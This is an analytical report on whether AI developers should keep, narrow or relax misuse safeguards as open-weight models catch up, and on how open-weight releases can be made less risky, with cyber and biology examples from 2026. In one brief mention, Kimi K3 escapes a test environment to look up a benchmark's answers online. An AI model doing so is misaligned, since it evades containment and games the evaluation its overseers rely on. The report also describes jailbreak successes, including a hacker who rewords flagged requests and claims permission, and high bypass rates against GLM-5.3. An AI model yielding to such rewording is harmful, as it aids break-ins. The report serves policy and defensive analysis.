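Attackers who switch to the open-weight model do a fraction *r* of the harm they would have done with the closed model, and those who don't switch do none. If 80 percent switch and the open-weight model is half as useful (*r* = 0.5), the safeguard averts 60 percent of the harm. If the open-weight model is 95 percent as useful (*r* = 0.95), the safeguard averts 24 percent. The share averted can't fall below 20 percent unless more attackers switch or the open-weight model becomes more useful than the closed one.

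The ExploitBench scores for building browser exploits give a rough idea of how *r* changed during 2026. In the table, *r* is estimated as the open-weight model's score divided by the closed model's, and 80 percent of attackers are again assumed to switch.

| Closed model with the safeguard | Open-weight alternative | r | Harm averted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | GLM-5.2 (June) | 0.37 | 70% |
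| Claude Mythos Preview | GLM-5.3 (August) | 0.95 | 24% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | GLM-5.3 (August) | 0.70 | 44% |

On these numbers, the benefit of keeping attackers away from Mythos Preview fell by about two-thirds in one summer. The same safeguard on the stronger Mythos 5 still had nearly twice the benefit it had on Mythos Preview. A new frontier capability restores the benefit until an open-weight model catches up.

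Benchmark scores are only a crude measure of usefulness. A model that passes most of the milestones but never takes control of the browser may be almost useless to a criminal, in which case the true *r* is lower than the table indicates.

The value of *r* also varies from task to task. Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* (2026) found that GLM-5.2 had technical depth comparable to closed models on short, well-defined problems. But it solved none of the challenges in CyScenarioBench, a test of long attacks in which each step depends on the last, while GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro all did better. Similarly, in the December range tests, *r* for Kimi K3.1 Pro was close to 1 relative to Mythos 5 on the small company networks, but close to 0 relative to OpenAI's newest models on the well-secured network. A safeguard on those OpenAI models that blocks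 only attacks on well-secured networks would avert nearly all the harm from the attackers it stops.

The developer then has to compare the benefit with the cost. Suppose the blocked attackers would do $10 million of harm a month with the closed model, and the safeguard costs $3 million a month in computation and users' lost time. If 80 percent of attackers switch, the safeguard averts $6 million of harm a month when *r* is 0.5 but only $2.4 million when *r* is 0.95. It stops being worthwhile when *r* passes about 0.88. If the developer can cut the cost to $1 million a month, the safeguard is worthwhile even when the two models are equally useful, because it still averts $2 million of harm. Cheaper classifiers therefore keep a safeguard worthwhile for longer as open models improve.

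### What the formula misses

The developer of a closed service can see what attackers are trying to do, so it can do more than refuse their requests. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude in attacks on about 30 organisations. The company banned the accounts, notified victims and worked with the authorities. It could have done none of this if the group had run an open-weight model on its own machines. However, Kapoor and colleagues point out that companies that host open-weight models know which models their customers run, so a developer might be able to arrange some monitoring with them.

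Many attackers do use closed models, and safeguards don't always slow them down. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) describes a hacker who broke into at least 14 companies with help from Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. He wasn't very skilled and often gave the models only vague instructions. He told them he had permission to test the systems. In more than 1,000 sessions, Opus 4.5 flagged nine policy violations and GPT-5.2 flagged one, and each time he got what he wanted by rewording the request.

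Uren concludes that guardrails matter less than making systems harder to attack, since a model can't tell legitimate security work from crime without knowing the user's intent. He also thinks the same hacker could now carry out the attacks with Qwen 3.6, an open-weight model. The case supports his view of refusals but is weaker evidence against monitoring, because someone who reviewed the sessions together might have noticed that one customer was "testing" 14 unrelated companies. The formula applies only to blocked attackers, so a developer should multiply its result by the share of attackers the safeguard blocks, which in this case was close to zero.

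Running a large model takes money and some skill, which keeps *s* below 1. But attackers don't have to buy the hardware. According to *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*, customers of Z.ai's paid service could get coding abilities similar to those of Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5 for as little as a quarter of the cost. Price will therefore deter few attackers. Attackers who also want secrecy have to rent or own servers, which is harder.

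Williams and colleagues note that attackers may not know a suitable open-weight model exists, and may therefore stay with a famous closed model even when it is less capable. They also note that attackers may get more from two models together than from either alone, for example by giving the difficult but innocent-looking parts of a project to a strong closed model and the openly harmful parts to an open-weight one. Relaxing the closed model's safeguards could then add harm even if an equally capable open-weight model is available, because the two models may be good at different things.

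Legitimate users also switch to open-weight models. Hugging Face did so during an emergency, and others may leave because of price, privacy or too many refusals. The developer loses their business, and the users may get somewhat worse results. Their switch probably also helps attackers a little in the long run, because a larger community of users produces better tools and instructions for running these models.

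### Which safeguards developers adopt

During 2025 and 2026, developers mostly kept the safeguards they could run with little computation and changed those that customers complained about. Anthropic and Google both began using probes to save computation, and OpenAI relaxes its heavier checks as it learns more about a model. Anthropic dropped its unpopular 30-day data retention rule within three months.

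Developers have been most reluctant to promise to stop development. Anthropic's original safety policy committed it to pause development if it couldn't put adequate protections in place, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation in London. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. The current version, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), separates what the company will do whatever its competitors do from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

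The first list includes classifiers, access checks, rewards for people who report jailbreaks, and protection against theft, at least for known biological and chemical weapons. The second list sets a higher standard for models that could help a well-funded team develop new weapons, requiring that developers make jailbreaks and theft difficult even for such a team. Anthropic says it can't promise to follow the industry-wide recommendations on its own because, if one developer paused while the others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace.

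The evidence that cost explains these choices is less direct. Williams and colleagues note that safeguards can be expensive and slow to build, but found no company framework that openly gives competitive disadvantage as a reason for weakening them. Adler (2025), who used to lead dangerous-capability testing at OpenAI, argues more directly in *Are We Ready for a ‘DeepSeek for Bioweapons’?* that as long as safety testing is voluntary, a company that delays a release to test more carefully risks losing its lead to a less cautious rival.

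Running costs can't be the whole explanation, because some developers lack defences that others already use. In July 2026, FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, attacked four closed models under identical conditions and estimated the cost of finding a universal jailbreak, defined as one that works on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a subject. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports universal jailbreaks for xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro at an estimated cost of less than $300 each. FAR.AI found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one would cost more than $14,000. These figures are for an attacker who uses FAR.AI's tools, and an expert might spend less.

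Every weakness FAR.AI found was of a known type, and other developers had already published defences against it and were using them. But the strongest safeguards had taken more than a year of steady investment, so staff time and management priorities seem to explain the difference better than the price of computation. The results also show that an attacker's best alternative may be a poorly guarded closed model, which is easier to use than a downloaded one. A developer that considers only open-weight models when estimating *s* and *r* will overestimate what its safeguards achieve.

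The nonprofit SaferAI tested the open-weight model GLM-5.2 and the closed model Claude Opus 4.7. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the tasks in offensive cyber work or dual-use biology, while Claude refused so often that SaferAI couldn't finish the cyber test. Z.ai had published no safety framework for GLM-5.2, but it was more careful with GLM-5.3 two months later. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai gave selected security partners access in controlled environments before releasing the weights. The delay was two weeks, which is a minor burden for a developer that still plans to publish, whatever its motive.

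### Clauses that let safeguards follow the competition

By October 2025, 13 AI developers had published safety frameworks, and Williams and colleagues found that at least six took competitors' models into account. Microsoft's framework explicitly included open-weight models in the comparison. The three largest American developers now take different approaches.

Since April 2025, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has allowed the company to adjust its safeguard requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risk has changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promises to remain more protective than the other developer. OpenAI's 2026 *Frontier Governance Framework* confirms that the *Preparedness Framework* is still the foundation of its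 approach.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) lists other public models among the factors Google considers before deployment. According to the framework, if those models are similarly capable and have few safeguards, "the marginal risk added by our external deployment is likely low".

In its May 2025 policy, Anthropic said that if a competitor passed a danger threshold without equivalent protections, "we might decide to lower the Required Safeguards". The 2026 version drops that clause and commits the company to maintaining its existing protections against known biological and chemical weapons. But Anthropic can still use marginal risk to justify going ahead with a model when the industry's total risk is high. It must then explain how its models and protections compare with those of competitors. If the argument plays a major role, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust,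 a separate oversight body, must both approve.

Anthropic also has clauses that work in the opposite direction. It promises to make a significant effort to match a competitor's protection if it has strong evidence that the protection is significantly better and could match it at similar cost.

The case for relaxing safeguards is that they waste money and inconvenience legitimate users once they no longer protect anyone. Anthropic adds that a careful developer that falls behind can no longer do safety research at the frontier. A clause written in advance allowing this also has an advantage over quietly weakening a safeguard, because the developer has to say what it is doing and why.

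The objections are mostly practical. A developer has to establish that the other model is as capable, that its safeguards are weaker, and that lowering its own to match won't increase the total risk. Williams and colleagues think companies could easily get each of these wrong, especially when they have a commercial interest in the answer. If everyone follows the same rule, the least careful developer sets the standard for the industry. A company that weakens a safeguard may also have trouble in court, since it would struggle to call a harm unforeseeable after building a protection against it. Williams and colleagues compare such a company to one of five asbestos mines where a worker was exposed before getting cancer. Exposure at any two would have been enough to cause it, so each mine could argue that it made no difference, but courts in some countries would hold all five liable.

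*Marginal risk is BS*, a forum post, argues that other dangerous projects would not morally excuse a hypothetical careless laboratory with a 1 percent chance of starting a pandemic every month. The argument is strong for accidents, because a second careless laboratory nearly doubles the danger. It is weaker for misuse, because a second model adds little for an attacker who already has an equally good one.

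These clauses are also easier to defend on practical grounds as a response to an open-weight model than to a careless closed rival. Anyone can download and test an open-weight model, and attackers can certainly remove its safeguards. The model also stays available, whereas a closed rival might repair its safeguards next week and leave a company that had copied it with the weakest ones. However, OpenAI's promise to remain more protective than the other developer requires very little against open weights, because almost any safeguard is more protective than none.

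### Deciding whether to deploy, narrow or retire a safeguard

A developer can work through the decision in this order:

1. Define the harmful task and the likely attackers. "Cyber misuse" is too broad, because *r* can be near 1 for one task and near 0 for another.
2. Find the best alternative those attackers could really use, including weakly guarded closed models.
3. Give both models the same tasks, with refusals removed, to estimate *r*. Make a high and a low estimate of *s*, since nobody can measure it well.
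4. Estimate the harm the safeguard averts, counting only attackers it would really stop. Then add the value of being able to observe them.
5. Add up the costs: computation, staff, false refusals, delay and lost customers.
6. Deploy or keep the safeguard if the benefit is clearly larger. If it is larger for only some requests, narrow the safeguard to those. If the answer depends on *s*, look for a cheaper version, such as monitoring without blocking, before retiring it.
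7. Compare the total risk with a fixed date. If it has become too high, tell governments and the public, even if the company's own contribution is small.
8. Decide in advance what will reopen the question, such as a new open-weight release or a new frontier model. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) recommends explicit triggers of this kind, because people can modify an open-weight model after release and make it more dangerous than its first tests suggested.

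Suppose a developer's classifier blocks two kinds of cyber request. One is to find and explain ordinary software flaws, which open-weight models can do as well as the developer's model. The other is to break into a well-defended network, which open-weight models can rarely do. The dollar figures in this example are invented.

| | Explaining ordinary flaws | Attacking a well-defended network |
|---|---|---|
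| Monthly harm by blocked attackers if unguarded | $2 million | $5 million |
| Share who switch (s) | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Relative usefulness (r) | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Share of harm averted | 20% | 92% |
| Harm averted | $0.4 million | $4.6 million |
| Monthly cost of the safeguard | $1 million | $0.3 million |

The developer should keep blocking attacks on networks and probably stop blocking explanations of flaws. Explanations cost more to block because many more programmers ask for them. But if only 40 percent of attackers switched to an open-weight model, blocking explanations would avert $1.2 million of harm, enough to justify the cost. Because the share who would switch is so uncertain, the developer could let these requests through but keep monitoring them, which removes most of the inconvenience and still gives it a chance to spot a criminal. It should test again when an open-weight model first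 breaks into a well-defended network.

Suppose a classifier blocks help with producing a dangerous virus. Without the classifier, attackers using the closed model would raise the yearly chance of a pandemic by 1 in 10,000, and the pandemic would do $1 trillion of damage, so the expected harm is $100 million a year. Nobody has measured *r* properly for this task, so the developer assumes the least favourable case, in which an open-weight model is equally useful. If 80 percent of attackers switch, the classifier still prevents $20 million of expected harm a year, so it is worth keeping if it costs $15 million a year.

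If the added chance were 1 in 100,000, the safeguard would avert only $2 million in expected harm and fail the same test. Adler acknowledges that few people want to attack others with biological weapons, and that getting laboratory materials may be a bigger obstacle than knowledge, so the smaller figure could be right. But the developer would be relying on a guess to remove a protection against irreversible harm. The open-weight model may also be much less useful than assumed, since good scores on textbook science questions don't show that a model can guide laboratory work.

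A better response to the burden on legitimate users is to narrow the safeguard, as Anthropic did for Fable 5, and exempt verified biologists, while still blocking everyone else's requests for help with making and spreading pathogens. The developer should run a proper comparison of laboratory help before considering anything more drastic.

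## Releasing open weights with less risk

A developer that plans to publish a model's weights has to do its safety work before release. It can change what the model knows, train it to refuse or to resist modification, and decide who gets it first. In 2026, Z.ai relied mainly on a short delay and Moonshot on removing data from its training set.

### Refusals and resistance to tampering

Refusal training is the cheapest option, since it takes only a small part of the training budget, but an attacker can easily remove it. Özcan and colleagues also cite research in which people accidentally weakened a model's safety training by fine-tuning the model for innocent purposes, and they warn that standard tests often fail to detect this.

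Tamper-resistant training tries to make the removal harder. In one approach, the developer's software repeatedly copies the model, fine-tunes the copy as an attacker would, and then adjusts the original so that the same attack would achieve less. The training looks for weights θ that minimise

errors on ordinary tasks(θ) + λ × dangerous ability(θ after a simulated attack)

where λ sets how much ordinary performance the developer will give up for more resistance. Simulating an attack of 50 steps takes roughly 50 times as much computation as one ordinary training step, so this is practical only for a short period at the end of training. The model may also learn to resist only the attacks it has met. Casper's estimate that such methods withstand a couple of hundred steps at most suggests that they delay an attacker by very little.

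### Removing dangerous knowledge

Data filtering takes dangerous material out of the training text, so the model never learns it. The main evidence comes from the experiment Casper described in his talk, which *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports in full. The researchers trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on about 550 billion tokens. Some models got all the text, while others got it with material related to biological threats removed.

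The filter worked much like the cascades that check users' requests. A list of technical terms flagged suspicious documents, and a classifier then selected which of them to remove. Filtering took less than 1 percent of the computation used for training.

The filtered models scored much lower on questions that stand in for dangerous expertise about biological threats, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities. They then attacked the models by training them for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens on text about biological threats. The filtered models were still substantially resistant, which is the tenfold improvement Casper described.

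Those 300 million tokens are only about 0.05 percent of the original training text, so the computation wouldn't stop a determined attacker. Finding the right text is probably harder, because a novice can't easily tell good virology from bad. An expert could, but would need the model less.

The filtered models could still use dangerous information when the prompt or a search tool supplied it. *Deep Ignorance* therefore recommends combining filtering with other safeguards. This limitation matters more now that people often run models as agents that can browse the web. Filtering should work best for knowledge that is hard to find online or hard to apply without background. The experiment also used small models, and a much larger one might infer some of the missing facts from related material.

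Filtering training data is attractive for an open release because it keeps working when an attacker runs the model on their own computer. It also adds nothing to the cost of inference and needs no identity checks or records of what people ask.

But filters also remove harmless documents, mostly on neighbouring subjects. Suppose a collection has a billion documents, of which 100,000 are dangerous. A filter that catches 95 percent of those and wrongly removes 1 percent of the rest will delete 95,000 dangerous documents and about 10 million harmless ones, and miss 5,000 dangerous ones. Losing 1 percent of the text hardly affects the model overall, but if most of the lost text is about virology and immunology, the model will be noticeably worse for vaccine researchers. They can't be given an exemption either, because the model doesn't contain the missing knowledge.

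A developer could also train an unfiltered version and offer it to verified defenders through a hosted service. Training both from scratch would roughly double the computation. If the filter applies only to the later stages of training, the two versions can share the earlier stages. This takes much less computation, but the filtered version keeps whatever it learned in those stages.

| Measure | Main cost to the developer | Cost to legitimate users | Resistance to fine-tuning |
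|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | A small part of training | False refusals | Very little |
| Tamper-resistant training | Heavy computation for a short period | Possibly a weaker model | Dozens of steps, a couple of hundred at most |
| Data filtering | Under 1% of training computation in *Deep Ignorance* | Less knowledge of nearby subjects | Substantial for up to 10,000 steps in biology |

Filtering also has to be planned before training, because a developer that discovers a new danger afterward has to repeat at least part of the training.

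### What Moonshot's cuts achieved

Moonshot used filtering to limit hacking skills in the open release of its commercial model Kimi K3.1 Pro. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that the model's ability to exploit flaws rose steadily as Moonshot scaled up post-training. The company traced the rise to security content in the general text used midway through training and to security tasks in reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. For the open release, Moonshot removed security material from both and kept ordinary programming tasks.

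It then compared the result with a version trained without the cuts. The test used recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel, with the usual protections switched on. The model got the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and had three attempts to make the program run code of the model's choosing. The other scores in the table, which are also Moonshot's, come from Constantin.

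| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash (open-weight) | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the cuts | 90.5% |

The cuts removed about a sixth of the improvement over Kimi K3. They also doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5 to 19 percent, which sounds more impressive. The practical effect on an attacker is probably small. If all the tasks were equally hard and every attempt were independent, someone with the released model would need between four and five attempts to match what the uncut version does in three. (Real tasks vary, and extra attempts won't help with one the model can never solve.)

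This effect is much weaker than in *Deep Ignorance*, for two likely reasons. Kimi K3.1 Pro is a further-trained version of Kimi K3, so Moonshot's cuts came too late to remove what Kimi K3 had already learned. Hacking also depends heavily on general programming skill, which Moonshot deliberately kept. A model can learn a lot of biology without learning a recipe for a pathogen, but a model that is very good at debugging has already learned much of what it needs to find security flaws.

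Moonshot's comparison also doesn't measure how quickly an attacker could restore the lost ability by training the model on security tasks. OpenAI tested for this in August 2025, before it published its gpt-oss models. *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* describes "malicious fine-tuning", in which OpenAI's researchers trained gpt-oss to be as dangerous as they could make it. For biology, they trained it on tasks related to creating threats and let it browse the web. For cybersecurity, they trained it on hacking puzzles. The resulting model was still weaker than OpenAI's closed o3 model, which was below the company's threshold for high risk. This contributed to the decision to publish gpt-oss.

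That is a much better test for an open release than checking how the model behaves as shipped. It can still underestimate the danger, because attackers can keep improving their methods for years after the developer finishes testing.

AISI met no refusals when it tested Kimi K3.1 Pro and, as Martin quotes, "did not need to jailbreak or modify it". The lack of refusals doesn't show that the filtering failed, because filtering removes ability and doesn't train a model to refuse. But Moonshot had left a lot of ability in place, and nothing in the model discouraged even a casual user from misusing it.

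According to Maier, Moonshot doesn't want open weights to push cyber capability beyond what the best existing models, open or closed, can do. The company defends the release by saying that its model remains behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. It adds that open models help defenders, such as teams checking old code that rarely gets a security review.

A minimum lag of three months would be a useful rule if other developers adopted it. It would give browser makers enough time to fix flaws, but fixing a flaw in a company server takes 87 days, which is nearly the whole lag. The rule also allows open models to become more dangerous whenever closed ones do. According to AISI, Kimi K3.1 Pro is the first open-weight model to reach the level of Mythos 5 on the institute's new ranges, so a release can follow Moonshot's rule and still give attackers capabilities that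 no earlier open-weight model offered.

### What Z.ai's delay achieved

Axios reports that Z.ai, by contrast, trained GLM-5.3 specifically to find vulnerabilities, by letting it practise cyber tasks in controlled environments. When the company announced the model on 14 August, it said it would hold back the weights while it tested and strengthened the safeguards. KrASIA, a business news site, reports that the most sensitive cyber functions were at first available only to selected partners and verified users.

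ChinaTechNews' *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) lists three kinds of protection: screening risky requests, monitoring the model's work, and training it to reject malicious tasks. Only the training changes the weights, so the other two mostly protect Z.ai's hosted service.

After the two weeks, Z.ai published the weights under the MIT licence, which allows almost any use, according to the DeepLearning.AI article *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. In simulated tests for Anthropic, Fasano and colleagues then used simple techniques to get past the model's safeguards between 64 and 100 percent of the time. The same attacks didn't succeed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Even at 64 percent, an attacker who made three independent attempts would succeed at least once about 95 percent of the time.

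Anthropic competes with Z.ai, and Anthropic's comparison partly reflects the difference between open and closed models. But the bypass rates are so high that GLM-5.3's refusals could hardly have deterred anyone who meant to misuse the model.

The delay itself helped a little. Z.ai published the model's scores on two cyber benchmarks before releasing the weights, so defenders knew roughly how capable it was. In the exposure formula used earlier, two more weeks reduce the share of systems still exposed by about 14 percent if the time constant is three months and by about 4 percent if it is 12 months.

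The example set by the two-week delay may matter more than the delay itself. A researcher at Concordia AI, an AI safety consultancy in Beijing, told reporters that, to the researcher's knowledge, no Chinese laboratory had previously cited safety publicly as a reason to delay releasing weights. Moonshot also published its weights after its hosted launch that autumn and described what it had removed.

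### Releasing a model in stages

A staged release leaves the irreversible step, publishing the weights, until last. In a full version, only selected defenders and testers can use the model at first. The developer then opens a hosted service, protected by classifiers, and monitors what people try to do with the model. It publishes the weights only after it has dealt with what it learned.

The results of each stage should be able to change the release plan. If partners find that the model can attack important software, the developer can wait for patches. If customers on the hosted service find a dangerous ability that the tests missed, the developer can train it out or decide not to publish the weights. A stage that ends on a preannounced date whatever the results gives defenders some warning, but it doesn't let the developer act on what the stage reveals.

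The hosted stage has been short:

| Model | Hosted launch (2026) | Weights | Days between | First government cyber results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 13 June | 16 June | 3 | July |
| Kimi K3 | 16 July | Due by 27 July | 11 | July, from tests before the weights were due |
| GLM-5.3 | 14 August | About two weeks later | About 14 | 17 September |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 23 October | 4 November | 12 | 8 December |

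The joint assessment of Kimi K3 by UK AISI and CAISI shows that a preliminary test can be done in 11 days. The fuller results for GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro appeared 34 and 46 days after launch, when anyone could already download the models. Some of that time presumably went into writing and review, but a hosted stage of about seven weeks would have let both developers see the results before deciding whether to release the weights. It would also have reduced the exposed share by about 40 percent for fast defenders and 12 percent for slow ones.

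Some problems take even longer to appear. Constantin mentions that Kimi K3 escaped from a test environment in August to look up a benchmark's answers online. By then Moonshot's deadline for publishing the weights had passed.

Delaying the release of weights hurts a developer, especially one with few chips. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* reports that Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions three days after it unveiled Kimi K3, because demand had overwhelmed its computing capacity. Publishing the weights lets other companies serve the customers Moonshot can't. Moonshot could therefore lose much more goodwill than Google would from a seven-week wait, and such a developer might reasonably ask for help with computing in exchange for a longer test.

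*Beyond the Binary*, a 2025 proposal by Özcan and colleagues, goes further than a staged release. It would make a model's degree of openness depend on a rigorous risk assessment, and developers would open a model only when there is credible evidence that people can manage its risks. A staged release normally affects when the public gets the weights, but under this tiered scheme the weights of some models might never be released, while those of a harmless small model could be released without delay. The paper notes that some of the ten most downloaded open-weight text models were about 400 times as large as others, which is a good reason not to treat them all alike.

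The tiered scheme is better for dangerous biology, where defenders may never be ready, while a staged release is easier to justify for most software flaws. Tiers are difficult because someone has to decide what counts as enough evidence. Özcan and colleagues found no common standard, and they point out that one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to open. A careful developer that stops at a middle tier may lose its users to the other company.

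### What governments and companies want

The European Union has the most developed rules. Its AI Act exempts developers of open-weight models from some documentation duties, unless a model is capable enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk. Developers of those models must evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents, whether the weights are open or closed. A voluntary Code of Practice, finished in July 2025, explains how to comply. Özcan and colleagues report that, because a model is hard to monitor after its weights are public, the Code puts more emphasis on safeguards before release, clear documentation and warnings to people who build on the model. That is sensible, but it relies most on the safeguards that are easiest for attackers to remove.

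American policy has changed direction more than once. President Trump rescinded the previous administration's reporting requirements in January 2025, and the guidelines that remained were voluntary. That year a White House adviser spoke in favour of American leadership in open-weight models. In 2026 officials became more worried about Chinese open-weight models. They did not ban them, but in July the White House accused Moonshot of using banned Nvidia chips.

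American companies disagree as well. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* notes that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, responded to GLM-5.3 within days by warning about open-weight models with cyber skills near the state of the art. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, had written that a world dominated by open-weight models could lead to "full AI communism". OpenAI sells access to closed models, although it has published open ones too. Saxe wants American laboratories to release open weights more aggressively because he thinks abandoning that market would be very risky.

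China's 2023 rules on generative AI cover both open and closed models, but Özcan and colleagues say the rules focus more on content control, intellectual property and users' rights than on testing for unexpected abilities. Officials have also shown enthusiasm for open releases. For example, the Beijing government's *Beijing-Based Enterprise Releases World's Largest Open-Source LLM* promotes Kimi K3 and says its full weights will be out soon. So the caution that Z.ai and Moonshot showed in 2026 seems to have been largely their own choice, and either company could drop it.

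### When the developer is in another country

A government has far more power over its own developers than over foreign ones. The US government could stop an American lab from publishing a model, but the models that worried it in 2026 came from developers in Beijing. A rule that blocked only American releases would leave attackers with GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro, and would deprive defenders of American alternatives they might prefer.

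The US government could instead act against the companies that distribute foreign models. For example, a US court could order Hugging Face, an American company, to remove a set of weights. Copies would survive on servers abroad, and criminals would have the least trouble finding them. Law-abiding companies would lose the model. Under such a ban, Hugging Face couldn't legally have used GLM-5.2 to investigate the July break-in.

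Export controls are more useful before a model's weights are published. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that they can still work after developers lose control of their weights, but only at the right chokepoints. Chips and rented computing are the obvious ones, since a developer needs both to train a model. But restricting them is imprecise. Z.ai didn't need a new base model for GLM-5.3, so restricting chips now might not prevent the next jump in capability. A chip shortage also gives companies like Moonshot another reason to publish weights and let others run them.

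An article on Lawfare, a website about law and national security, concludes that trying to keep dangerous models away from bad actors will fail, and advises governments to improve the security of public and private systems instead. Improving security should be the main policy for software, because it works against models from any country. The article's argument is less persuasive for biology, where slowing a release by even a few months may be one of the few useful things a government can do.

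Governments can also use the hosted stage to prepare, without a foreign developer's permission. Once Z.ai or Moonshot opens a paid service, a testing institute in another country can usually buy access like any other customer, measure what the model can do, and warn hospitals and software maintainers before the weights are released. With 12 days' notice, the institute needs to have its tests, staff and contact list ready in advance.

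## Checking whether defenders kept their lead in 2026

From the end of August 2026, anyone could download GLM-5.3, a model nearly as good at building exploits as Claude Mythos Preview. Defenders had almost five months to prepare before then, so the autumn was the first real test of whether a head start helps. As far as anyone knows, defenders found the autumn's worst flaws before attackers did. But attackers began exploiting some of them within hours of disclosure, and some victims of break-ins couldn't get help. Open-weight models may have contributed, but the best-documented cases didn't depend on them.

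### The April predictions

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, it warned that similar capabilities would soon spread and that the effects on economies, public safety and national security "could be severe". The podcast host Rob Wiblin said that if the model reached criminals or hostile states, "it would be an actual disaster". The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz expected chaos, because attackers would have unknown flaws to exploit in nearly all software. In October, Lambert, of the newsletter Interconnects, collected these statements as examples of views he had been arguing against.

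Lambert had set out his own view in April, in Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*. He accepted that the danger was more tangible than when people had worried about OpenAI's GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-4 in 2023. But he expected an open-weight equivalent of Mythos to be expensive to run. He guessed that it might have 8 trillion parameters and need around 100 high-end chips, at about $10,000 a day, which would exclude most people who could download it. He also thought that open models usually took 6 to 18 months to reproduce a closed model's capability, and called this delay a blessing.

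Lambert was too optimistic about time and cost. GLM-5.3 took less than five months. It reuses the base model of GLM-5.2, which has 753 billion parameters, less than a tenth of his guess. Ament and colleagues spent only about $1,000 per Firefox version on computation for their exploits. Lambert was right that open models would stay closest to the frontier in narrow areas such as code. He had also said he didn't know how much defenders could fix during months of private access.

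The warnings are harder to score because "could be severe" is compatible with almost any outcome. Wiblin and Mowshowitz described what would happen if attackers got Mythos in April, when most defenders had never used it. But attackers got a comparable model after Project Glasswing had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. A fairly mild autumn could mean that the fears were exaggerated or that the head start worked. It is hard to tell which without knowing how many of those flaws the partners fixed in time.

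### From GLM-5.3 to "Black October"

The first reported uses of GLM-5.3 were defensive. Z.ai launched OpenVuln, a service that uses the model to scan code for vulnerabilities, according to *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About—and Waited for—Is Here* (2026). Z.ai also reported 2,436 flaws in 269 software projects, including 1,097 of medium or high severity and some that were about 40 years old (SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026)).

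For several weeks there was little public sign of harm. Then, on 21 October, the maintainers of PHP, a programming language used by about 70 percent of websites whose server language is known, released fixes for two critical flaws. An attacker could use the flaws to take over a web server without a password. *AI uncovers massive flaw in web's foundational code* (Sabin, 2026) reports that officials from the US to Japan told companies to install the patch or consider taking their sites down. Wikipedia took some services offline while it patched them.

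Security workers named the month "Black October". According to *Black October* (Scribner, 2026), the name covers much more than PHP, including disruption at platforms for software developers, leaks of data about public schools, and break-ins at public companies. Banks were also finding unauthorised AI agents in customers' accounts.

OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* reports that researchers at the security firm Calif found one of the two PHP flaws with GPT-5.6 Sol, a closed model, through an OpenAI programme for open-source projects. The firm Wiz independently found both. The flaws had existed for more than a decade, and Wiz said that exploiting them took an exceptionally complex chain of steps. Without AI they might have stayed hidden for years longer, so the emergency arose partly because defenders succeeded in finding them.

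Calif made its discovery in August. Krazit (2026), in *How the security community found the PHP flaws*, reports that the companies involved nearly managed to keep it secret until the patches were ready, but the process broke down at disclosure. Attackers moved to exploit the flaws within hours, according to Global Rift's *"Black October" Shows How AI Is Changing the Economics of Hacking* (2026). It isn't known which models, if any, those attackers used. An open-weight model could certainly have helped, given what GLM-5.3 did with Firefox's patches, but it is an assumption that one did.

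The open-weight model GLM-5.3 reportedly beat GPT-5.6 Sol on CyberGym, the test of reasoning about vulnerabilities. For about seven weeks before the PHP disclosure, from the end of August to 21 October, criminals could download a model that was arguably as good at this work as the one Calif used, while the flaws were still unpatched on most of the web. OpenAI says that, to its knowledge, no attacker found them first, though a careful spy who had found them would have tried to leave no trace. If OpenAI is right, having the model wasn't enough. Calif also had skilled researchers who knew where to look, and few criminals may have been looking at all.

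Two months from discovery to release is half of a four-month lag. If companies then took 43 days to install the patch, the median Verizon reports, the whole process would take about 103 days. Defenders would have to find a flaw like this within the first 19 days of the lag to finish before an open-weight model caught up. Companies presumably install emergency patches faster, although the owners of neglected websites may not.

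### The strain on incident responders

Incident responders are the specialists whom companies call after a break-in. Reuters surveyed 16 response, technology and insurance firms about October, and most reported large increases, often of 30 to 100 percent. Claims Journal's *Overwhelmed Cyber Firms Turn Away Hack Victims as AI-Powered Attacks Surge* (2026) gives these figures:

| Firm | Change in October 2026 | Compared with |
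|---|---|---|
| Sygnia | Three times as many attacks | October 2025 |
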